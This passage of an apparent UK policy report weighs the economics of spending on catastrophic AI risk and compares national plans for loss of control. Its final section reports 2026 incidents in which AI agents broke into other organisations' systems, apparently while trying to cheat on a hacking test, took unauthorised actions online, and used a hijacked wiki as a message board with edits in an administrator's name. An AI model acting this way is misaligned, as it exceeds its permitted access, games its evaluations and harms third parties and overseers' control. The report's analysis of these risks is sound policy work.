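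Charging for all ten years, with everything else in the baseline the same, reduces the best level of spending to zero. It rises above zero once the risk passes about 2.4%, and reaches about 8% of GDP at a risk of 5%. The simpler estimate of 1.8% falls to about 0.2%, which would still be around $50bn a year for the United States. The abstract of the published chapter, also by Jones, repeats the conclusion that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP. Jones told Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, according to Gilson (2026).

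Ministers should not quote the 8% or 15.8% figures on the basis of that draft. The model is more useful for showing how abruptly the justified spending changes with the assumptions. If two people agree about the value of life but differ modestly about the risk, or about what money can achieve, one could conclude that the government should spend nothing and the other that it should spend a twelfth of the economy.

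### How well the spending works

The results in both papers depend mostly on how effective they assume the spending would be, which neither has measured. Jones did not know what share of the removable risk a year's GDP would eliminate, so he treated every value from 0 to 99% as equally likely. Shulman and Thornley rely on a judgement that, in a large imagined set of worlds like ours, their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this "a low bar", and they may be right.

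The two estimates differ by a factor of about 20 per dollar. In Jones's baseline, the first $1bn lowers the risk by about 1 in 8 million. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, an average $1bn lowers it by 1 in 400,000. Both figures could be right, because Shulman and Thornley's package covers three dangers and Jones's covers one. The effect of spending could also vary widely within AI. A few million pounds for the first team able to test a model for weapons knowledge might achieve far more than the same sum added to an industry that already spends billions.

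AISI's comparison of two models' safeguards suggests that spending can make misuse harder, but nobody knows how much delaying misuse for longer lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

Safety research could also raise the risk, if it does more to make models powerful than to make them safe. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it would lower the risk by one in 5 million, so it would be worth about £28m to the UK, compared with £138m if it were certain to lower the risk by one in a million.

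The Green Book recommends pilots and evaluations of earlier work to reduce this kind of uncertainty. Officials can't run a trial to measure whether testing prevents extinction, but they could record how often developers changed a model after one of AISI's tests, and whether they would have found the flaw anyway. If developers rarely changed anything, the case for more testing would be much weaker, whatever the odds of catastrophe.

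### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who worked on climate change, argued that the expected loss from some dangers (the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do) may have no upper limit.

How much the largest disasters add to the expected loss depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A 1 in 10 chance of losing £1bn is an expected loss of £0.1bn. If a loss ten times larger is always a hundred times rarer, the £10bn loss adds only £0.01bn, the £100bn loss adds £0.001bn, and the total settles at about £0.11bn. If a loss ten times larger is only ten times rarer, each tenfold increase adds another £0.1bn and the total keeps growing. Statisticians say the second pattern has a "fat tail". *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) treats the costs of pandemics as an extreme example.

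Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with an assumption found in many economic models, including the one Jones uses, that the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. A £1,000 loss that a rich person would barely notice could kill someone who has nothing else. Weitzman showed that if people have too little data to rule out a collapse in income to near zero, the expected harm can be infinite, and society should then be willing to give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger.

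*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that if destruction is permanent, the harm is infinite. Any probability above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

One objection to treating extinction as an infinite loss is that it would justify spending the entire budget on any imaginable route to extinction, whether AI, an asteroid, a physics experiment or a new crop. It also prevents governments from ranking these risks, because a 10% chance of an infinite loss and a one-in-a-billion chance both have an infinite expected loss. The argument can even support opposite policies, such as banning advanced AI because it could kill everyone and building it as fast as possible because it could stop an asteroid.

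According to Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, the Yale climate economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had assumed societies so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. Real societies spend only modest sums looking for asteroids. This shows that people don't accept that such risks justify unlimited spending, though people can be wrong about what is good for them.

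Capping the loss is a more practical answer, but the result depends on the cap. If only the UK's present population counts, at £2m per person, the loss can't exceed £138 trillion, and removing a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth at most £138,000. Counting a trillion future people at the same rate would raise that to £2bn. Shulman and Thornley wanted to avoid that kind of excess, and a government answerable to living voters has good reason to set its cap close to the one based on the present population.

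Even with the cap, the sum includes tiny probabilities, since AISI's own threshold is a fall of 1 in 2.1 million. People often guard against smaller risks than that. Wearing a seat belt on a single short trip lowers the chance of death by much less than one in a million, but it is sensible because fastening the belt takes almost no effort and records of many crashes show that belts work. There are no such records for AI, so a minister should ask how the money would lower the risk, and should turn down a proposal if its supporters can't explain why it is more likely to help than to harm. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that calculations are indispensable for exposing inconsistencies, but that no agreed set of principles can settle every policy.

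### How far to trust the estimates

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor examined how a forecaster might justify an estimate of this risk. There are no past cases to count, and the extinction of other species or the conquest of one society by another is too different to help. No one has a theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to track an asteroid. That leaves personal judgement, which they think looks more scientific than it is when expressed as a percentage.

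They added that nobody can check who is good at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred separate dangers a 1% chance of happening, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, the result fits both forecasts fairly well, because the chance of no disasters was 37% by the first forecaster's figure and 90% by the second's. There will never be a hundred cases of human extinction to test forecasts against, and nobody would be left to check them if it happened.

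The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, made the most careful attempt to improve on individual guesses. In its 2022 tournament, specialists in various dangers debated for months with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over shorter periods. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, but the debates hardly narrowed the gap.

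It is hard to know which group to believe. Specialists know more about AI, but people who expect a disaster are more likely to choose a career in preventing it. Superforecasters are better calibrated on ordinary questions. Both groups underestimated recent progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given about a 2% chance and specialists about 9%. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but it is little evidence about whether fast progress ends in catastrophe.

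Surveys of AI researchers produce higher numbers. In the largest one Jones cites, run by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate from more than 2,500 people who had published in leading outlets was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These questions also covered humanity's permanent loss of power, which could happen without anyone dying. Shulman and Thornley, who use an earlier survey in the series with a median of 5%, warn that researchers' answers in a previous round had changed implausibly with small changes in the question. Expertise in building AI also may not make researchers good at estimating the odds of human extinction.

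Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ministers shouldn't treat a figure of 3% as if it were as reliable as a flood estimate. The numbers can still be useful, because a minister who refuses to use any probability still has to set a budget, and every budget implies a view about the odds. The table puts a monetary value on the risk to the UK at different probabilities, assuming AI would kill all 69 million people. It ignores discounting and the differences between the questions.

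| Chance of catastrophe | Value if spending removes 1% of the risk | Value if it removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (AI researchers) | £69bn | £690m |
| 3% (tournament specialists) | £41bn | £410m |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | £5.2bn | £52m |
| 0.01% (an invented sceptic) | £140m | £1.4m |

Five years of AISI at its current budget cost £330m. A superforecaster could support that spending if the work removed 1% of the risk, while a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should oppose it if the work removed only a thousandth of 1% of the risk. The argument over funding should be at least as much about how far the work reduces the risk as about how likely the disaster is.

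### Spending that survives the disagreement

Shulman and Thornley point out that risk estimates need not be accurate if they only have to exceed some low value. This is often true for a budget like AISI's. A minister could think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still fund the institute, because it would have to prevent only 33 deaths a year on average and could do so by helping to stop attacks on hospitals. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" are an even safer use of public money, because common emergencies, such as criminal cyber-attacks and failed software updates, may be enough to justify them.

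The Green Book provides a precedent for planning without agreed odds. It says that officials cannot assign probabilities to different climate futures, but they must still test a long-lived project, such as a bridge, against both 2°C and 4°C of warming. The government could test AI spending in the same way, using one scenario in which progress slows and harms stay familiar, and another in which companies lose control of a capable system. Research that keeps options open, such as better methods for detecting deception in models, would have some value in both.

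Expensive restrictions are harder to justify. Suppose a rule delayed the use of advanced AI and cost the UK 1% of GDP, about £30bn, for one year. To be justified, it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 4,600. The tournament's specialists, who put the risk at 3%, could support the rule even if it removed less than a hundredth of that risk. A superforecaster would have to believe that it removed about 6%. The hypothetical sceptic in the table should oppose it even if it removed the risk completely. The decision therefore depends on the odds of catastrophe and on the benefits that people would miss. Jones notes that in his earlier work, relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered ordinary mortality, for example by curing diseases.

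### What else the money could buy

The basic cost-benefit calculation shows whether a programme is worth more to people than it costs. A government with a fixed budget also has to consider what it would give up to fund the programme, and for AI safety the most direct alternative use of the money is the health service.

Health officials measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, each equal to a year of life in full health. England's medicines adviser, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, has long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In a widely cited 2015 paper, the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that additional NHS spending produces one QALY for about £13,000. On that estimate, £66m would buy about 5,100 QALYs.

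If everyone in the UK died, the loss would be roughly 2.8 billion years of life, assuming people have 40 years left on average. To match the NHS's value for money, each year of AISI's work would have to lower the chance of this by about 1 in 540,000. That is still a small reduction, though nearly four times what the basic calculation required. Large programmes have a smaller margin. Shulman and Thornley calculate that their package would be worth $412bn at $100,000 a QALY, only just above its cost. At $50,000 a QALY, which American analysts often use, the whole package would be worth about $206bn, less than its cost, though they believe many of its parts would still be worth funding.

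Pandemic prevention is a stronger rival for funding because governments know more about the odds, and the case for it doesn't depend on a forecast about an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley observe that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has occurred about once a century, which suggests an annual chance of around 1%. They estimate that the US could spend up to $32bn a year to reduce that chance by 0.2 percentage points. For the UK, 211,000 deaths valued at £2m each come to £422bn, so the same reduction would be worth about £840m a year before counting any economic damage.

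The odds of nuclear war are less certain. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale war over the next century at around 3%, and other estimates they cite are higher. Most of the measures they list are diplomatic and cheap, costing the US perhaps $10bn over a decade, but they acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects. One recommendation, taken from *Future Proof*, is for the UK to promise not to put AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. This would cost very little and reduce the risks from both AI and nuclear war.

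A government can't test each item on such a list separately and fund everything that passes. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, build on their earlier finding that decisions about different catastrophes depend on each other, so separate cost-benefit tests can give the wrong answer. Suppose people would give up 30% of their income to prevent any one of five disasters. They can't give up 150% to prevent all five, and after paying for two or three they would be poorer and less willing to pay for the next. This hardly matters for budgets in the tens of millions, but it would matter a great deal for spending on the scale that Jones proposes.

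The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends on the risk of others. Preventing a pandemic is worth less if AI is likely to kill the same people a few years later. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds more generally that a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing extinction. If there were a 2% chance of extinction every year, a project that paid off in 30 years would have only a 55% chance of benefiting anyone. Slow projects, such as training a new generation of safety researchers, would lose the most value. The paper recommends binding international agreements to hold governments to longer planning horizons.

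The Treasury's Green Book allows officials to compare benefit-cost ratios only between options with the same objective. They could use the ratios to choose between two ways of testing AI models, but not between AI testing and cancer treatment. The Green Book also says that officials appraising defence proposals usually look for the cheapest way to achieve a given level of security, without putting a money value on that security. If ministers appraised the AI Security Institute in the same way, they would not have to show that the protection was worth £66m.

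Staff may be AISI's scarcest resource. The Green Book tells officials to assume that anyone a new programme hires would otherwise be working elsewhere. If AISI recruits a researcher from a bank, the country loses some financial analysis and gains some safety work. A researcher recruited from an AI company's safety team becomes an independent tester, but the company loses someone who was making its models safer.

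## How other governments' plans treat the same risks

How much British spending achieves depends partly on other governments, because most of the companies building frontier AI are American or Chinese. This section compares the plans of the United States, China, the European Union and Australia on four points: whether they mention loss of control or catastrophic AI risk, who is responsible for these risks, what research the government funds, and whether there is an emergency plan.

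### The United States before 2025

In October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It did not dismiss the concerns, but argued that the best policies for the next few years were almost the same whether or not they were justified. In either case, the government should tackle existing safety and security problems and fund research on longer-term ones.

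That is a good argument for research, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for "no regret" policies. It works less well for emergency plans and legal powers, because people who fear a loss of control would want some plans and powers that nobody else would, and a government can't create them in a week.

Congress took up extreme risks of every kind six years later, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022. A Senate committee had wanted a new interagency body to estimate how likely each danger was and check whether the government could keep working through it, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. In the final Act, Congress gave the job to existing officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The US Code requires them to "coordinate" an assessment, the word British ministers had used for the Office for AI's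 task on long-term risk.

The US assessment had to cover the next 30 years, according to RAND (2024), the research organisation that carried it out. The UK's risk register covers five years at most, so the US had already adopted the longer view that members of the House of Lords were asking British ministers to take.

RAND's researchers studied six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. They found that the overall risk of a global catastrophe had been rising and would probably rise further in the coming decade. AI did not fit neatly into the list because much of its danger lay in making other disasters more likely. The researchers considered how it could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of essential systems, and treated "human disempowerment", in which people lose the ability to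 direct their own future, as a separate route to catastrophe. This is close to a severe loss of control, but it also includes control lost gradually.

Besides an assessment, the Act called for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test that strategy. People would need food, water and shelter after any disaster, but a strategy for distributing them would not help officials decide who could order a company to shut down its AI agents.

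President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024) set out which American agencies should look for such dangers. It made the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies, which could choose whether to have their models tested. The institute's tests were to cover cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without human direction. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would run classified tests.

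Donald Trump became president three months later. Within a week he had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which the memorandum was meant to carry out.

### The 2025 Action Plan

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, such as cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction. It does not mention loss of control.

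The plan does, however, propose research relevant to this risk. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular answer, and proposes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. Better methods for controlling models would also be useful for preventing catastrophes, whatever the motive for funding them. The plan gives no budget for the programme.

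The plan also has a short section on emergencies, which calls for changes to the federal playbooks for cyber incidents so that the officials who handle an attack also consult those responsible for AI. It recommends new standards and portable equipment for response teams, and a centre where operators of essential services can share information about threats. These measures would help when an AI system breaks or someone attacks it, but they would help less if the system were carrying out the attack and running on computers in several countries.

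Two other proposals could make a loss of control harder to handle. The administration wanted agreements giving the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency. That makes sense in a war, but in an AI emergency officials might need authority to switch computers off. The administration also encouraged companies to release open models, which nobody can withdraw after release, but left the decision to each developer.

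### The federal testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security for too long, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Congressman Jay Obernolte noted in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* that many of the institute's functions stayed the same.

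The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new wording makes policy on long-term risk harder to follow. If an ordinary chatbot officially counts as super intelligence, readers can't tell from the term whether a plan deals with systems far more capable than today's.

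The centre received $10m in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte that would make the centre permanent and provide $20m a year. Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100m. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need.

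The centre has had problems besides money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By November the centre had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

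Moving the testers closer to the president could give them more influence, which they have lacked. In 2026 the government imposed export controls that temporarily blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested the Anthropic models days before they went offline, but that its results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers. But moving the testers could also take away their freedom to report unwelcome results, which matters more now that outsiders can't read their reports.

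### The June order and the September Accord

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. The order was titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step.

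The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the single page, and the companies agreed to four layers of checks. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains, each company would have:

- controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or gaining access they should not have
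- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports

The first layer comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Action Plan. It covers a model's alignment as well as its capabilities, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it applies during training. It could therefore cover accidents that happen before a model is released, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

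But the companies face no penalty for ignoring the Accord. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow test. The signatories agreed only that turning the promises into law might make sense "over time".

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Nothing published by early October gave the force a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

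### Why the administration rejects binding rules

Trump has argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that it was not clear which powers he meant. The export controls on Mythos and Fable are a real example of such power, though, and show that a president can stop a model quickly. They are a poor substitute for a rule because no developer knows in advance which test result would trigger them, and a president with different advisers might let the same model through.

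He has also said that only China benefits from opposition to AI, and that whoever wins in AI wins overall. This argument is much stronger if the main danger is China getting ahead than if it is a system nobody controls, which would threaten the winner too. Both dangers could be real, in which case the downside of a rule depends on how much it would shorten America's lead. Two weeks of testing would shorten it very little, while a ban on training larger models might eliminate it.

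The vice-president, JD Vance, said that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". The House of Lords committee that warned of regulatory capture had a similar worry. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules, and they may welcome them if smaller rivals can't. The Accord is also open to this objection. Six of the largest companies signed it and will meet regularly to set their own standards, which Crowell & Moring expect to raise competition concerns. Congress, by contrast, could hear from their rivals before passing a law.

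Trump also wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy, and he called AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*. Audits would cost firms of this size little, though some regulation could bankrupt a company. His hoax claim conflicts with RAND's assessment for his own Department of Homeland Security, and nobody has evidence that would rule out an AI takeover. His administration has nevertheless commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers.

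A better argument for caution is that nobody knows how well the rules would work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts because it was still uncertain how well legal and policy measures work against catastrophic AI risk. The effectiveness of voluntary promises is equally uncertain, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for rules that would produce evidence, as Casper and colleagues propose.

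Some American states have acted before the federal government. California has passed laws on validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make several of the Accord's principles binding.

### China

China's approach is harder to judge from outside, because officials publish their principles but much less about how they apply them.

In February 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that included AI among the risks for officials to monitor. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that the country needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. China put AI into its main emergency plan before the UK published its analysis of chronic risks.

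China's emergency plan is a general framework with no AI scenario. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order. A runaway AI system could start as an accident and become a threat to public order by the next day. Chinese officials may have decided who would take charge in that case, but they have not published a decision.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, is more explicit. It describes a future in which AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Preventing loss of control is one of its principles, and it calls for people to keep the final say over important decisions. Its wording goes well beyond the American Action Plan. Like the UK's 2021 strategy, however, it confuses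 matters by bringing in self-awareness.

The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but China does have binding rules for AI. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The published standard for these assessments deals mostly with content, such as political material and discrimination. There is no well-known case of officials holding back a model because it did badly on a test of loss of control.

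Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, which gives officials a firmer basis for requiring tests for these risks. Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories already do safety research, and in 2025 several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The association is a network and has not published a budget to compare with AISI's.

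### The European Union

The EU places its main duties on developers. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for harm that could spread widely because a general-purpose model is highly capable or has many users. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

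The code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act's own definition of systemic risk does not mention loss of control. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes as possible sources.

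This is the most precise official definition in the four plans, and it comes with obligations. A company that signs the code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, let outside evaluators examine its models in most cases, and send the EU's AI Office a report before release. If a model copied itself out of the company's control, the company would have five days to report it. That is a short deadline by regulatory standards, but agents could spread in hours.

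Developers must meet the duties in the Act whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which British ministers have no specific power to do.

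The EU spends little public money on the subject by comparison. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors for about €9m of work on testing models, and one of the six parts covered loss of control. The EU expects developers to pay for most of the rest. This saves taxpayers money, but regulators need their own experts to judge whether a company's tests are any good. The AI Act contains no plan for what governments would do if a model escaped. Responsibility for civil emergencies stays mostly with the member states.

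### Australia

Australia published its National AI Plan in December 2025. The safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, describes "the future prospect" of AGI as an emerging threat on which Australia's security agencies work with those of other countries. Like the British sentence of 2021, this mentions the risk without giving a budget, deadline or scenario. It does not use the term "loss of control".

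Australia's Department of Home Affairs leads on AI and national security, while regulators deal with AI in their own sectors. Ministers announced A$29.9m for a new AI Safety Institute, whose remit covers both "upstream" risks from how developers build models and "downstream" harms to the people who encounter them. Critics wanted Britain's institute to look at present harms as well, and the Australian remit includes them. The Australian institute is small but has many tasks, including testing advanced models, advising ministers and helping regulators enforce consumer law.

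The Australian government wrote that AI was likely to create "new and unknown threats" and that its general crisis framework would cover major AI incidents. It said it would consider how the framework should handle them so that every department knew its role. A general framework is a sensible place to start because it already sets out how ministers and agencies share information, but in December 2025 the government had not yet decided whether AI needed anything more.

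### The four plans compared

| | Names loss of control? | Who is responsible? | Public research | Emergency plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not in the 2025 plan; the 2024 memorandum listed "system autonomy" | A federal centre tests models; nobody owns the whole risk | $10m a year for the centre; control research with no stated sum | General disaster strategy and cyber playbooks |
| China | Yes, in guidance | The internet regulator and emergency authorities | State-backed laboratories; no published total | AI is in the national plan, without a published scenario |
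| European Union | Yes, in the code of practice | Developers, supervised by the AI Office | About €9m for tests; developers pay for most other work | None specific to AI, but the Commission can order a recall |
| Australia | No, but it names AGI | Home Affairs for security; regulators for their sectors | A new safety institute | General crisis framework, with AI roles under review |

The table compares what governments have written, which can differ from what they do. American officials wrote the least about loss of control, yet they blocked two frontier models in 2026. There is little public evidence that Chinese officials test for loss of control, although they wrote about it vividly.

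### Why the plans differ

Where AI developers are based partly explains these differences. The EU is a large market with few frontier companies, so it can set rules whose cost falls mostly on foreign firms. But France, home of the AI developer Mistral, joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the Act in 2023. The United States has most of the leading companies, so its officials can get access informally more easily but have more to lose by imposing delays. Australia has no frontier developer, so it has little development to regulate directly and relies on partners for information.

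Rivalry is another part of the explanation, but a smaller one than American politicians suggest. China is in the same race and still included the risk of losing control of AI in its guidance. Guidance requires little of a government, though, and China might abandon it if it slowed Chinese companies. Rivalry also can't explain why American policy changed so much between October 2024 and July 2025, when the competitors were the same and the most obvious difference was the president.

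Existing law matters too, because governments tend to fit a new danger into systems they already have. China and Australia put AI into general emergency frameworks. The EU has strong powers over products sold in its single market and weak ones over emergencies and national security, so it treated dangerous AI mainly as a matter of product safety. In the United States, export controls let the president block a model without a new law, which may have made one seem less urgent. Four cases are too few to separate these causes neatly.

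### Does a middle-sized country's spending make a difference?

Critics can argue that British or Australian spending on research is futile because people in both countries will suffer anyway if an American or Chinese company loses control of a model. The British government can't order a company in California to stop. In September 2026 the US government showed that it could even interrupt the supply of models to AISI.

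The objection is serious, but it shows only that the value of the spending depends on whether the leading developers use the results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of AISI's work would lower the chance of everyone in the UK dying by 1 in 100,000, but only if the leading developers adopted its methods. If each death is valued at £2m, this would be worth about £1.4bn, so the £66m budget would be justified if the chance of adoption were at least 5%. If the work could lower the risk by only 1 in a million, the chance of adoption would have to be at least about 48%.

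There is some evidence that companies use foreign research. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI and none found by the American centre. But these findings mostly helped the companies improve products they wanted to sell, so they don't show that a company would abandon a profitable model because of a British finding.

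There is less evidence for China. Chinese developers don't routinely give the UK's AISI their unreleased models, but they can read published research and use AISI's free testing software. Publishing some findings could also help make models more powerful, but it is the main way for a middle-sized country to influence companies that have no reason to talk to it.

Standards spread most easily when they come from a large market. American companies follow the European code because they want to sell to about 450 million people. The UK has about 69 million people and Australia about 28 million, so a developer could find it easier to leave either market than to comply with an expensive rule. Their standards are more likely to spread because they are useful or because another jurisdiction writes them into its law.

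A small contribution can also achieve more when the leading powers are doing little. The American centre has little money and no longer publishes its results, so other governments need British results more. If Congress gave the centre $100m and let it publish again, an extra £10m for AISI might achieve less. That would be a reason to review the British budget then, but not to cut it in advance.

The futility argument does not apply to resilience. If a British hospital can treat patients during a long computer failure, British patients benefit, and no foreign company has to cooperate. A country that can't prevent a disaster abroad has more reason to prepare for its effects at home.

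The argument is much stronger against national restrictions. If the UK alone banned a dangerous model, British businesses would lose the use of it, but criminals overseas could still use it to attack them, so the ban would only partly protect the country. Such restrictions need other countries to join in, and the British government plans to seek an agreement on human control of AI when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to WSOC-TV (2026).

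## The UK's preparations for loss of control in 2026

Until mid-2026, British ministers' efforts on loss of control went mostly into research. Then AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers, and officials had to think about emergencies.

### The incidents of mid-2026

Carrillo (2026) reports in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* that in June an OpenAI agent researching health statistics got into files on an Australian government site. The site holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials said they knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

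The July attack on Hugging Face was larger. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face and reached its production database, the live data behind its service. PoliticsHome called it the first known case of AI systems hacking another company on their own, and reported that the agents had been looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR, the American testing group, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. There are no reports that either incident injured anyone or stopped an essential service.

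On 28 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine hacking test, according to its *Incident Report*. Testers had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (8%) an agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the 8% is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

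A fourth case became public in September. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May, they made some edits in an administrator's name. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it.

Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and obscures other important issues. The objection is fair when it comes to responsibility, since people designed the tests and decided what the agents could access. It matters less to an emergency planner, who has to stop the activity whatever caused it.

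For planners, the delays are as worrying as the break-ins. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July. If the target had been a British hospital, officials could have spent that week looking for a criminal gang.

### The measures of 12 October

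Narayan, the AI minister, set out the government's response in a speech at Imperial College London. He cited the Australian incident and said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would breach Britain's own cyber defences, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Cabinet Office published a list of measures the same day, including some decisions and some promises to look into a subject.

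| Measure | Status on 12 October |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Decided. Two pilots had helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses, and officials were extending the work |
| Test the latest models | Under way at AISI |
| Work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents | Under way at AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, with no published plan or deadline |
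| Identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses | To be examined |
| Change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, or related rules, to protect essential services from AI risks including loss of control | To be explored |
| Support the verification of developers' claims | Promised, with details "in the coming months" |

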